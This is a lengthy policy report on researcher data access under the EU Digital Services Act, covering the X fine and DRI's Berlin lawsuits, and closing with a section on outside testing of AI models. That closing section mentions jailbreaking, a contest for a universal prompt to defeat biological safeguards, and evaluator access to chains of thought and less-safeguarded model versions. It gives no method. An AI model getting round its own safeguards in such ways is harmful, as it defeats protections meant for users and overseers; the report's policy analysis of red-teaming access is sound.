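CrowdTangle, which Facebook bought in 2016, let journalists and researchers see how public posts spread on Facebook and Instagram. Getting an account often depended on knowing someone at the company, according to Klinger, Ohme and Seiling. Reporters used it to list the posts that attracted the most reactions and comments, and right-wing commentators often topped these lists. Facebook complained that the lists gave a false picture of what people saw, since a post can draw thousands of angry comments without reaching many users. The objection was fair, and the obvious remedy was to release view counts.

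Meta opened the Meta Content Library to researchers in 2023 and closed CrowdTangle on 14 August 2024. The replacement is better in some ways, since researchers can search public posts, pages, groups and events on Facebook and public content on Instagram, and can see view counts that CrowdTangle lacked. But they have to apply through the University of Michigan and do much of their analysis inside a controlled computer system, as YODA's users do. Meta limited eligibility mainly to academic and nonprofit researchers, so most commercial newsrooms lost access just under three months before the 2024 US election.

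## Europe's right to public platform data

The Meta Content Library is also one of the tools companies use to meet their duty under the Digital Services Act (DSA). *Finally, Access* (Ohme and Seiling, 2026) describes the right this law gives researchers as the first of its kind.

The DSA's strictest rules apply to very large platforms, meaning online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission, the EU's executive, decides which services qualify and enforces these rules. By September 2026 it had designated about 25, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). They include social networks, online shops, porn sites and, since August, ChatGPT, which the Commission classed as a search engine.

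These companies must look for and reduce "systemic risks" that come from the design or use of their services. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) lists the main kinds, which include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, human rights, public health, children and mental well-being. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

*Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* (Seiling, Iglesias Keller and colleagues, 2025) explains that critics have called the idea of systemic risk vague and object that companies do much of the interpreting themselves. Because the term is vague, almost any serious question about a platform could count as research on a systemic risk, but a company that doesn't want to share data can also argue that a particular project doesn't qualify.

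### What Article 40(12) requires

Under Article 40(12), a very large platform must give qualifying researchers access "without undue delay" to data that is publicly accessible on its service, in real time where that is technically possible. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* gives the number of likes, comments and reposts as examples. A study of an election may need these numbers for a million posts, which is too many to copy by hand.

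To qualify, a researcher has to:

- be independent of commercial interests;
- disclose who funds the research;
- be able to keep the data secure and protect personal information;
- ask only for data that the project needs, and only for as long as it needs them;
- use the data solely for research that contributes to detecting, identifying or understanding systemic risks in the EU.

Researchers who want non-public data under Article 40(4) need approval from a national authority, while those who want public data apply directly to the company. Applying directly makes some sense, because people can already see the data and requiring official approval would slow access. But it also lets the company decide which researchers get data to study its own service.

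The DSA doesn't define "publicly accessible". A Verfassungsblog post (2025) argues for the ordinary meaning, under which researchers should get whatever a platform shows the public. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) reports that companies have used narrower definitions and that Meta has changed its own three times since it launched its research tool.

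### 143 applications and no approvals

The clearest figures on applications are for X, because the European Commission demanded the company's records during an investigation. The figures appear in the Commission's ruling that fined X, *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025).

The duty began to apply to X on 28 August 2023, but X had no application form for the next ten weeks. It later said that researchers could have bought its commercial API or written to a general email address. None of the researchers the Commission interviewed had known of any way to apply for free access. X's users write several hundred million posts a day. The commercial API cost $5,000 a month for a million posts, and a cheaper version offered 10,000 posts a month.

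X put an application form online on 9 November 2023. Researchers had submitted 143 applications by the end of the year, and X approved none of them before 26 January 2024. By 8 May it had admitted 12 researchers. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) gives the acceptance rate at that time as 4.7%, which would mean about 255 applications if the rate is based on those 12 admissions. Thousands of academics had used Twitter's old free programme, which allowed them ten million posts a month. X's standard offer to the researchers it accepted was one million posts a month for about six months.

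X told the Commission that it had responded promptly to 96.4% of applications. This may well be true, because its first email usually came after about a week and was either a rejection or a notice that the review had begun. Approval took much longer. X announced nearly all its approvals on two days, 26 January and 22 April, so a researcher who applied just after the first date would have waited about 12 weeks even with a perfect application.

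Some of the applications may have been poor, so a low acceptance rate doesn't prove that X was unfair. The Commission listed 12 rejected projects that seemed to qualify and examined four closely. X objected that officials had picked those four because its reasons for rejecting them looked especially weak. That criticism is fair, and the four cases can't show how many rejections were wrong. But some of X's rules were wrong for every applicant. For example, it turned down researchers for being outside the EU, though the law doesn't require them to be inside it. One of them answered several rounds of questions over four months before X rejected him because of his location, which it had known from the start.

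X's form also asked about the applicant's board members and "indirect" sources of funding. X said this information was optional and could help researchers prove their independence. Two researchers told the Commission they feared that X wanted to map who funded the whole field. Their fear was plausible, since X had recently sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate.

Other platforms have also made applying for access laborious. Seiling and colleagues counted 8 questions on Snap's form and 55 on Meta's, and they describe long exchanges in which companies pressed applicants to narrow their projects step by step. Some of this evidence comes from a survey by the DSA 40 Data Access Collaboratory, a project of the Weizenbaum Institute and the European New School of Digital Studies, which invites researchers to report how their applications went. X complained that an early report on the survey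 relied on volunteers and didn't disclose its sample size. People with a grievance are probably more likely to respond, so researchers can use the survey to learn what goes wrong but not to estimate how often.

### What the research tools leave out

Bekavac and Palmieri tested whether researchers who do get access can find the posts users see. During the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 German election, they ran automated accounts and recorded everything that Instagram's Explore page and TikTok's For You feed showed those accounts. They then looked for the same posts in the Meta Content Library and TikTok's research API.

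Researchers could not access almost half of the Instagram posts (49.35%), because Meta excludes accounts with too few followers. On TikTok, between 17.7% and 23.3% of the posts became inaccessible within weeks, often because they had broken TikTok's rules, and the rate was roughly double for political posts. The tools also omitted many details about the remaining posts. TikTok sends 186 pieces of information about a post to a user's browser and gives researchers 32 of them. For Instagram, the figures are 236 and 100. Much of the missing information concerns the platform's decisions, such as whether it had labelled a post or shown it to fewer people.

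Missing posts can badly distort a study. Suppose 10 of every 100 posts in people's feeds contain a false claim about how to vote, and the platform removes 6 of those within weeks. A researcher who searches afterwards will find 4 false posts among the remaining 94, or about 4%, and will underestimate the original share by more than half.

The Instagram figure probably doesn't apply to everything people see on the app, because Explore mainly recommends posts from strangers, and small accounts may be more or less common elsewhere. Companies have a reasonable case for withholding a post that its author has deleted, but a weaker one for leaving out a post just because its author has few followers when Instagram is still recommending it to strangers.

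Bekavac and Palmieri could measure these gaps only because they had collected the posts themselves. A researcher who relies entirely on the official tool cannot tell what is missing, much like the academics who worked for months with Facebook data that left out half of its American users.

### The Commission's cases against Meta, TikTok and X

On 24 October 2025 the Commission announced that Meta and TikTok appeared to have broken the rule on public data (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025)). It thought their application procedures and tools were burdensome and often left researchers with partial or unreliable data, according to SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025). These findings were preliminary, so the companies could still answer them or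 offer binding commitments to avoid a fine.

X received preliminary findings in July 2024, and on 5 December 2025 it became the first company fined under the DSA. The fines totalled €120 million: €40 million for failing to give researchers access, €45 million for misleading "verified" badges and €35 million for a poor archive of advertisements. The researcher-access fine comes to about €48,000 for each day between when the duty to give access began and the decision. The Commission lowered the fines because the law was new.

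The decision also settled, at least for now, several arguments about what Article 40(12) means.

| Question | X's position | The Commission's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Can the company charge? | Yes, researchers often have grants to pay for data | No, X has to provide free access |
| Must researchers be in the EU? | Yes, partly because sending data abroad is risky | No, but the research must help to explain risks in the EU |
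| Must they belong to an organisation? | Yes, a non-profit one | No |
| What can they study? | Only projects "directly and exclusively" about systemic risks in the EU | Any project that contributes to understanding those risks, including comparisons with other countries |
| Can the company's terms forbid scraping? | Yes, because it strains servers and costs X revenue | Not for researchers who qualify |

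X argued more convincingly that if regulators treat a company's past generosity, such as Twitter's old academic programme, as the legal minimum, other companies will have a reason to offer less. This is a real risk, but most of the breaches don't depend on the comparison with Twitter. Charging researchers or rejecting them for living outside the EU would break the rule even if Twitter had never offered anything. X's privacy argument was weaker, because it sold the same public data to anyone who paid $5,000 a month. The Commission dropped one complaint, about the six-month limit on access. X said it had extended access for all four researchers who had asked.

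X then had to write a plan to fix the problems. The Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, judged the plan insufficient in June 2026, mainly because of how X proposed to audit it. The Commission accepted the plan anyway in July, after clarifying what X had to do (European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026)). X promised free access, faster and better screening, and terms that no longer forbid eligible researchers from scraping public data. It has until about mid-January 2027 to make the changes, and an outside auditor will then check them.

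Bekavac and Palmieri doubt that this is enough. X promised "appropriate volumes of data" without saying how much, and it can still use technical measures to block scrapers that its terms allow. They want the auditor to compare the data from X's research API with what users see, as they did for Instagram and TikTok. That seems like the right test, because an auditor who checked only for a form and a fee waiver would not notice if the API left out half the posts.

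Samuel goes further in *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers*, writing that "No platform has ever volunteered this access." This is too strong, since Twitter volunteered access through its old academic programme, though no law stopped the company from ending it.

The other two cases have advanced one part at a time. In December 2025 the Commission accepted commitments from TikTok on advertising while its investigation of researcher access continued (PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*). A year later it secured binding commitments from Meta on how users report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions (Euronews' *Meta must make it easier to report illegal content under EU rules* (2026)). The Commission had made separate findings against Meta on those issues in October 2025.

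### Suing X in Berlin

Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a Berlin nonprofit that studies online political debate, asked X for public data so it could look for manipulation before Germany's 2025 federal election. X refused, and DRI decided not to wait for the Commission to act.

Democracy Reporting International (DRI) at first won an urgent order from the Berlin Regional Court for unrestricted access to X's data until shortly after the German election, as it announced in *Court Orders X to Allow Our Research on the German Elections*. But it lost the case in May 2025. German courts grant urgent orders only to people who act urgently themselves, usually within one or two months, and the court held that DRI had waited too long. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) presents the result as a partial victory because the court agreed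 that it could hear the case. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering give the claimants' side, as they work for DRI and for the Society for Civil Rights (GFF), which helped DRI sue. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research (2025) also welcomed the ruling because it could make lawsuits possible in other national courts.

DRI moved faster on its next project. It asked for public data from 1 January to 30 June 2026 to study foreign interference and bot networks around Hungary's parliamentary elections, gave X strict deadlines, and sued as soon as X refused. This time a different judge at the same court decided that the court had no jurisdiction, and DRI appealed.

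EU rules normally require people to sue a company where it is based. For X that is Ireland, where lawsuits are expensive and losing one can be ruinous for a small research group. The rules make an exception for torts, which are wrongs that entitle the victim to a legal remedy. On 17 February 2026, Berlin's Higher Regional Court held that refusing data to a qualified researcher falls under this exception, so DRI could sue in Germany.

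The court then ordered X to give DRI access through its API until 30 June, with no limit on volume. It rejected X's arguments that only individuals can be researchers and that DRI didn't qualify because it was an "activist organization". Most importantly, it held that Article 40(12) gives researchers a right of their own, which they can enforce without the Commission's help.

Going to court was much faster for DRI than relying on the regulator. The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023 and took almost two years to reach a decision. X's deadline for fixing the problems is more than three years after the case began. DRI got its court order less than seven weeks into the period it wanted to study, before Hungary voted.

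But most researchers probably can't count on getting an urgent court order. An election has a date, which makes it easy to show that a delay would ruin the research. Someone who wants to study how an app affects teenagers over five years would find it much harder to convince a judge of the urgency, and an ordinary lawsuit takes longer. DRI also had help from GFF and a commercial law firm, Hausfeld. Its order helps only DRI, whereas the Commission's decision requires X to change its rules for everyone. The Commission could also demand internal records, which is how outsiders learned about the 143 applications.

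Other German courts don't have to follow the Berlin ruling, and Peers notes that the EU's own courts haven't yet decided whether private parties can enforce the DSA at all.

### Opposition from the US government

American officials have attacked the DSA as censorship. In December 2025, weeks after the fine, the US government announced visa bans on five Europeans, including Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the law. On 28 January 2026 the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee published the Commission's decision against X, which it had obtained by subpoena, and called it "the EU's full secret censorship decision".

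Article 40(12) doesn't require anyone to remove a post, and the data it covers are already public, so the objection is wrong about the article itself. It has more force against the DSA as a whole. Platforms must reduce risks to "civic discourse", a vague phrase, and a study that finds such a risk could lead a company to take down lawful posts. X's lawyers made a version of this argument in Berlin, saying that DRI's research was a way to interfere in elections. They didn't persuade the court, which treated the study of foreign manipulation before a vote as a clear example of research on systemic risk.

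Individual researchers also face pressure. Alvarado Rincón and colleagues report that the House committee published documents with the unredacted names of European disinformation researchers, some associated with DRI. A researcher who hopes to work or attend conferences in the US now has a reason to avoid the subject, even if every platform approves her application for data.

X is also trying to overturn the fine in court, and the US government has said it will join the case on X's side, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. *Text of EU's X decision sheds light on ‘rigid’ evidence rules* (Brandstätter and Hirst, 2026) points out that one likely issue is whether the Commission's tight limits on access to its evidence kept X from defending itself properly. If X won on that ground alone, the judges might never decide what Article 40(12) requires.

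## Europe's vetted route to internal platform data

Article 40(4) gives researchers access to data beyond the public data covered by Article 40(12), such as what the algorithm recommended to each user. Each EU country's Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority that applies the DSA, decides which researchers get access, instead of the company. The coordinator vets them and, if they pass, sends the platform a binding request for the data on their behalf. Their status as "vetted researchers" applies only to the project they described.

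Article 40(4) couldn't work until the Commission had written the procedure. The Commission adopted it in July 2025 as a delegated act (a regulation that fills in the details of a law), *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which took effect on 29 October. According to Bruns, no application had succeeded by mid-September 2026, so the legal text is still the best guide to how the later steps should work.

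The delegated act's preamble gives examples of data that researchers can request, including histories of what individual users saw and did, the data behind personalised recommendations, advertising prices and archives of moderated posts. Researchers can also request the results of A/B tests, in which a company tries two versions of a feature on different users.

### A request for recommendation logs

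Suppose a team at a university in Lisbon wants to know whether a video app recommends extreme dieting videos to teenagers who have already watched one. The team needs the app's recommendation logs, which record what the app showed each user and when. The company behind the app has its EU headquarters in Dublin.

The team starts with the company's data catalogue. Every very large platform must publish one that describes the data the platform holds and how it would prefer to share them. The catalogue doesn't have to be complete, and the team may ask for data it leaves out. But it's hard to ask for a log when you can only guess that it exists, as the academics who worked with Meta on the 2020 election studies discovered. According to Bruns, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, said in a September 2026 talk that the catalogues were underdeveloped and very superficial.

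Next the team applies through the DSA data access portal, which the Commission runs. The conditions for public data apply here too, but each member must also belong to a research organisation, and the team must promise to publish its results free of charge. A team comparing three apps would need to submit three applications.

The team has to show that it needs all the data it requests. It might compare teenagers who had watched a dieting video with similar teenagers who hadn't, and count how many in each group were shown an extreme dieting video within a week. If the true shares were 6% and 5%, the team would need about 8,200 users in each group, by a standard formula, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A request for the logs of 16,400 users over a few weeks is much easier to defend than a request for every user's logs.

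The team can send its application to Portugal's coordinator or directly to Ireland's, the media regulator Coimisiún na Meán. Portugal's coordinator would make only an initial assessment. The coordinator of the country where the platform is established always makes the final decision, as Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA* (2025) explains. That coordinator may consult outside experts, who must have no ties to the company or the researchers.

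If the Irish coordinator approves, it sends the company a "reasoned request", which specifies the data, how the company must provide them, and when access starts and ends. It also publishes an overview of the request on the portal, so later applicants can see what a successful one looks like.

### What the company can object to

The company can't simply refuse. It has 15 days to ask for an amendment, and the DSA allows only two grounds.

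The company can say that it doesn't have access to the data, for example because it deletes its recommendation logs after 30 days or because encryption prevents it from reading them. The coordinator then checks whether the company has backed up the claim and whether the problem is permanent.

Alternatively, the company can argue that access would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. Suppose it says the logs would reveal how much weight its algorithm gives to each signal. The coordinator must consider how likely and serious the harm would be, and whether the chosen form of access already prevents most of it. If the team can only read the logs on a protected system and can't copy them, the objection is much weaker. Article 40(6) of the DSA also requires the company to propose an alternative,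 which here might be the same logs without the weights.

According to the preamble, commercial considerations are a reason to change how researchers get the data, but do not automatically justify withholding it. EU courts apply a similar test to drug companies' trial reports, requiring a company to show specific harm from releasing particular passages.

The coordinator that issued the request also decides on the objection, within 15 days. A company that disagrees can ask for mediation at its own expense. The coordinator may decline to take part, and if mediation fails, the coordinator's decision stands. Either side can still go to court. According to the law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a company that thinks the researchers aren't entitled to any data may have to appeal as soon as the reasoned request arrives, under the tight deadlines of Ireland's Broadcasting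 Act.

If a company still doesn't hand over the data, the Commission can fine it, as it fined X over public data.

### Sixteen weeks or thirty-three

The delegated act and Article 40 of the DSA set a limit for almost every stage. The totals below ignore public holidays.

| Stage | Legal limit | If the company doesn't object | If every stage takes the full time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator decides on the application | 80 working days | 16 weeks | 16 weeks |
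| Company asks for an amendment | 15 days | – | about 2 weeks |
| Coordinator decides on the amendment | 15 days | – | about 2 weeks |
| Company asks for mediation | 5 working days | – | 1 week |
| Both sides agree on a mediator and begin | 20 working days | – | 4 weeks |
| Mediation | 40 working days | – | 8 weeks |
| Total before the company has to deliver | | 16 weeks | about 33 weeks |

On paper this timeline is reasonable, since sixteen weeks is slightly less than the median wait of 123 days for patient-level data from cancer drug trials. A coordinator could also cut the slow case to about 21 weeks by refusing mediation. Still, a team that wants to study an election would have to apply long before the campaign begins.

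The process can take longer than either total. The coordinator can exceed 80 working days in "duly justified cases", and the delegated act doesn't limit the extension. The coordinator also chooses the delivery date, which only has to be reasonable. A lawsuit could add much more time.

### Using the data and publishing the results

The coordinator decides how the Lisbon team gets the logs. The company might send them as files or through an interface, or the team might have to work in a secure processing environment, a protected computer system that researchers can't take the data out of. The company or a third party can run this system.

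The delegated act addresses several problems that earlier researchers had with such systems. The operator must provide enough computing power for the project. The company must supply codebooks and other documentation for the data, and it can't restrict standard analysis software or make the team delete files unless the reasoned request says so. The researchers who read the Study 329 patient files one page at a time had no comparable protection.

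The delegated act gives the company no right to approve or edit the findings, although the conditions of access can include a non-disclosure agreement. The coordinator can end access early if the researchers no longer meet the conditions.

Checking the team's work will be harder because vetted researchers are not allowed to show the data to a journal's reviewers or to colleagues outside the application. Anyone who wanted to repeat the analysis would have to submit a new application, and so would the Lisbon team if it wanted to use the same logs for a second project. Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi, who made one of the first applications, suggest in *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) that very sensitive research may need new forms of peer review.

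### Why Ireland decides most requests

Many large technology companies have their EU headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish coordinator has the final say on requests for their data. In September 2025 it was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025). These included the seven that researchers most wanted to study, among them TikTok, Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X. Designations have since risen to 28, according to Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*.

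The survey, which ran from March to May 2025, gives a rough idea of the demand. Of the 116 researchers who responded, 103 planned to apply within a year of the launch. They expected to submit 602 applications in total, 448 of them in the first six months. Of those 448, 317 concerned platforms established in Ireland.

These figures are not a forecast. The survey spread through research networks and personal contacts, and 28% of respondents worked in Ireland. Members of the same team may have counted the same application twice, and planning an application is much easier than writing one. But even a fraction of the planned applications would be a lot for one authority to handle, because each raises separate questions about privacy, security and trade secrets.

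Coimisiún na Meán encourages researchers in other EU countries to apply through their own coordinator first. Portuguese officials, for example, are better placed to judge whether a Portuguese institute counts as a research organisation. This should save the Irish staff some time, but they still have to do a full assessment themselves. Coimisiún na Meán also accepts documents only in English or Irish, according to its *Vetted Researcher Data Access*.

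### The first year of applications

Goanta and Iamnitchi's team applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. The team, two computer scientists and a legal scholar at two Dutch universities, wanted to study paid political content on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that TikTok's research tool didn't deliver reliably, and for internal data such as posts users had reported and TikTok's guidelines for enforcing its rules.

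The researchers applied through the Dutch coordinator. The Irish coordinator refused the application on 19 February 2026, about 80 working days later, finding that they had failed five of the seven conditions. It found that they hadn't justified the amount of data or the period they requested, or said enough about security, commercial independence and what they would publish. They also hadn't proved that they worked at their universities, because the supporting documents were in the wrong language.

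Two members of the team had taken part in a pilot at the European Research Council, an EU funding body, where the groups involved discussed how Article 40 should work in practice. If people with that preparation fail on most of the conditions, the procedure is probably too hard for most academics without legal help. Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves, because they treated the application like a grant proposal when it is a legal procedure in which the coordinator's decision must be able to survive a court challenge. They advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start.

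They had also applied before much guidance existed. MLex reported on Ireland's detailed guidance for applicants on 20 February, the day after their rejection, in *Irish regulator clarifies application process for DSA researcher data access* (2026).

On 19 May 2026 the Commission and several coordinators met the platforms to prepare for the first reasoned requests. Coordinators across the EU had received 49 applications by then, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). That is about a ninth of the number that researchers in the Irish survey alone had expected to submit within six months. Most of the applications were for social media data, on subjects such as illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features, and the coordinators were still assessing them.

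On 16 September, Weller said that coordinators had still not approved anyone and often went through several rounds of questions with applicants. A coordinator grants vetted status and issues the reasoned request at the same time, so no platform had received a request and no researcher had received any data.

All 49 applications would have reached the limit of 80 working days by about the middle of September. The coordinators must therefore have rejected them, extended the deadline or treated them as incomplete, but nobody has published figures that show which. Some of this delay is normal for a new procedure. It took three years to get the first trial reports out of the European Medicines Agency, although that was because the agency did not want to release anything. The platforms have not yet received any requests that they could resist, so the delay so far has come from the difficulty of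 the applications and the time coordinators take to check them.

Some coordinators are still telling researchers that the route exists. Slovenia's coordinator scheduled a meeting for 2 December 2026 to present it and start building a network of interested researchers, according to Hunsky (2026), in *AKOS*. The coordinator plans to write national guidelines in 2027.

### Money, membership and undefined terms

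The DSA gives researchers a right to data but doesn't fund their research. In the Irish survey, funding was the most commonly named barrier, cited by 58% of respondents. Only 16% had full funding for their planned applications, and for some of the others, funding depended on getting the data. A funder may reasonably want to know that a team will get the data before paying for three years of salaries. The delegated act helps a little, because a team can apply for data while a funder is still considering its proposal.

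Less wealthy universities are at a particular disadvantage. Only 39% of the respondents had access to a secure processing environment, and a third said their organisation lacked infrastructure or legal resources. Forty-three percent worried about legal, personal or safety repercussions from studying the platforms. That fear is understandable after X's lawsuits, and vetting by a coordinator does not protect researchers from being sued over what they publish.

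The requirement to belong to a research organisation excludes freelance researchers and most journalists. Charities and campaign groups can qualify if they do scientific research in support of a public-interest mission. Everyone else is limited to public data, so a reporter who used CrowdTangle before Meta closed it couldn't use this route. A decent argument for the restriction is that the Lisbon team would handle records of what thousands of teenagers watched, and a university has security staff and can be held responsible if the records leak. But a newspaper with the same staff could make the same promises, and the coordinator isn't allowed to consider them.

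The vagueness of "systemic risk" is less of a problem here than with public data, because a coordinator interprets the phrase instead of the company. But Matheson, which advises companies on these rules, calls the question of whether a project contributes to understanding systemic risks inherently complex, and expects case law on Article 40(4) to develop quickly. The first few vetted researchers may have to wait while judges decide what the phrase means.

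"Data" has no definition either. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms take advantage of this by treating data as ready-made sets of anonymous totals, which are of little use to researchers who want to read internal documents or individual posts. The examples in the delegated act make that narrow interpretation hard to defend, since they include individual users' histories and records of changes to moderation systems. However, the examples are in the preamble, which guides interpretation but isn't binding by itself.

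The Irish survey suggests why researchers might prefer this route despite its difficulties. Of the 27 respondents who had applied to platforms' own access programmes, two received all the data they asked for, 16 received part and nine received nothing. Under Article 40(4), the company does not decide how much data to hand over.

### Who would vet researchers under the American bill

US senators from both parties have proposed a similar right in the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which they announced in 2021 and reintroduced in 2023. Congress hasn't passed it. Under the bill, researchers would submit proposals to the National Science Foundation (NSF), the government agency that funds much of American university research. The Federal Trade Commission would be responsible for privacy and security safeguards.

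The NSF has decades of experience getting scientists to judge each other's proposals. Europe's coordinators are mostly regulators of media, telecoms or consumer markets, and they have had to learn this work from scratch. Ireland's coordinator has tried to make up for its inexperience by hiring academics for its vetting team. The NSF also awards grants, so it could in principle pay for the projects it approves, which no European coordinator is set up to do.

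The American design wouldn't remove the bottleneck, because one agency would review every proposal. It would also depend more on which administration is in power. The president appoints the NSF's director, and *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025) describes growing US government cuts to funding for work on subjects such as fact-checking. An administration that regards research on disinformation as censorship could stop approving it without changing the law. EU law, by contrast, requires coordinators to be independent, and a researcher rejected by Ireland's coordinator can challenge the decision in an Irish court.

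## What AI law now gives outside researchers

Neither US federal law nor EU law gives outside researchers a general right to examine a frontier AI company's unreleased models, code or internal records. Most AI laws passed since 2024 give access to officials, and some push companies to bring in evaluators. Researchers who choose their own questions mostly have to work with released models, and the companies' terms of service can make even that risky.

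### When testing a chatbot breaks the rules

A researcher testing whether a chatbot will help someone make a weapon has to ask it for that help, often in hundreds of ways. The company's filters can't easily distinguish her requests from those of a person who wants the weapon. OpenAI's terms forbid users to bypass its safety measures, and Anthropic's usage policy forbids "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) without the company's permission. A company that detects the tests can close her account, which ends the study, and could in principle sue her.

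*Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* (2024), by the psychologist Gary Marcus and the film artist Reid Southen, showed that the image generator Midjourney could produce near-copies of film stills. Midjourney banned Southen after he posted early results, closing his account and the new ones he opened to continue the work.

American researchers also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring charges under it for good-faith security research. But a study of whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice to some ethnic groups isn't obviously security research, and the policy doesn't stop a company from suing.

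*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asked AI companies to promise not to sue people for red teaming or close their accounts for it. Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. The promises would cover people who do this in good faith and follow reasonable rules for disclosing what they find.

The promise not to ban researchers' accounts is harder to keep, because anyone caught misusing a model can claim to be doing research. Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies let universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers in advance, or give banned researchers a fair appeal. Advance approval would keep out most impostors, but it would also favour people affiliated with a university, as Europe's vetting process for access to platform data does.

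After reading a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its existing protection for security researchers to "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues found the scope unclear. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug-reporting programmes for other companies, published standard terms that a company can adopt to authorise good-faith AI testing. Companies also run contests, such as one in 2025 in which OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single universal prompt that defeated the biological safeguards on its ChatGPT agent. OpenAI chose the question, selected the entrants and required them to sign a non-disclosure agreement, which gave it control over what they could publish.

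### The Copyright Office's decision on section 1201

Researchers also worried about copyright law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act makes it unlawful to break a digital lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress grants exemptions on the advice of the US Copyright Office. One exemption covers good-faith security research, so researchers asked for another for studies of bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. The Justice Department's computer crime section supported the idea.

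In October 2024 the Copyright Office advised against the exemption from section 1201, and the Librarian followed its advice. The researchers had shown that account bans, usage limits and terms of service hindered their work, but the exemption would have removed none of these obstacles. The Office also wasn't persuaded that common techniques, such as writing a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards, involve breaking a digital lock. It accepted that the research was important and suggested that Congress or other agencies were better placed to help.

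The decision seems right about what the obstacle is. It even helps researchers somewhat, since a company would find it harder to argue that an unusual prompt violates section 1201. But it doesn't give them immunity, because a court could read the law differently. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027.

### What the European Commission can inspect

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold the main frontier models exceed.

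The Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. Under Article 91 it can demand documents and information from a company. Article 92 lets it go further and evaluate the model itself, for either of two reasons:

- it wants to check whether the company is obeying the law, and the documents aren't enough to tell;
- it wants to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office.

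To evaluate a model, the Commission can request access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It must state its reasons and set a deadline. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about the model's internal testing and safeguards. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can also restrict a model's availability and fine the provider up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million.

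Article 92 doesn't mention model weights. Its phrase "further appropriate technical means" looks broad enough to include them, but a company could still dispute how much access a particular evaluation requires.

Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the Commission may appoint experts who are independent of AI providers to evaluate a general-purpose AI model. A university professor could read a frontier company's source code this way, but she would be answering the Commission's question. The Act's confidentiality rules protect trade secrets and source code, and Article 92 doesn't require the Commission to publish the results.

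The scientific panel has slightly more freedom. Its members can warn the AI Office about a risk they have identified themselves, and can ask the Commission to demand information they need for their work. This is the closest the Act comes to letting outsiders choose what to investigate, although the Commission decides whether to send the demand.

Everyone else can only file complaints. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) describes an online tool through which any person or organisation can report a suspected breach to the AI Office. A researcher who finds a dangerous flaw can use it to submit evidence, but filing a complaint doesn't entitle her to see anything in return.

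### What the Code of Practice promises evaluators

The Act requires companies to test models with systemic risk but doesn't require them to use outside testers. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, goes further. Signing it is voluntary. Companies that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, while those that don't have to show it some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on evaluators, and Meta refused to sign.

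Before releasing a model with systemic risk, a signatory must test it and, with two exceptions, also have qualified independent evaluators test it. The signatory must give these evaluators adequate access, information and time.

One is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model whose risks the company has already assessed and found acceptable. This makes sense for a minor update. It should rarely cover a company's most capable new model, but the company makes the comparison itself.

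The other exception applies if the company can't find a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for instance through a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The company then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model is safe enough. Few organisations can test for biological or cyber risks at this level, so a company could need this exception in good faith, but it could also try to qualify by writing a call that almost nobody can answer.

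The Code's rules for the period after release are more useful to independent researchers. To help it monitor the model, a signatory must give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to:

- the most capable version on the market;
- the model's chains of thought, which are the reasoning text it writes before it answers;
- the version with the fewest safeguards, such as one that the company has trained to be helpful but not to refuse dangerous requests.

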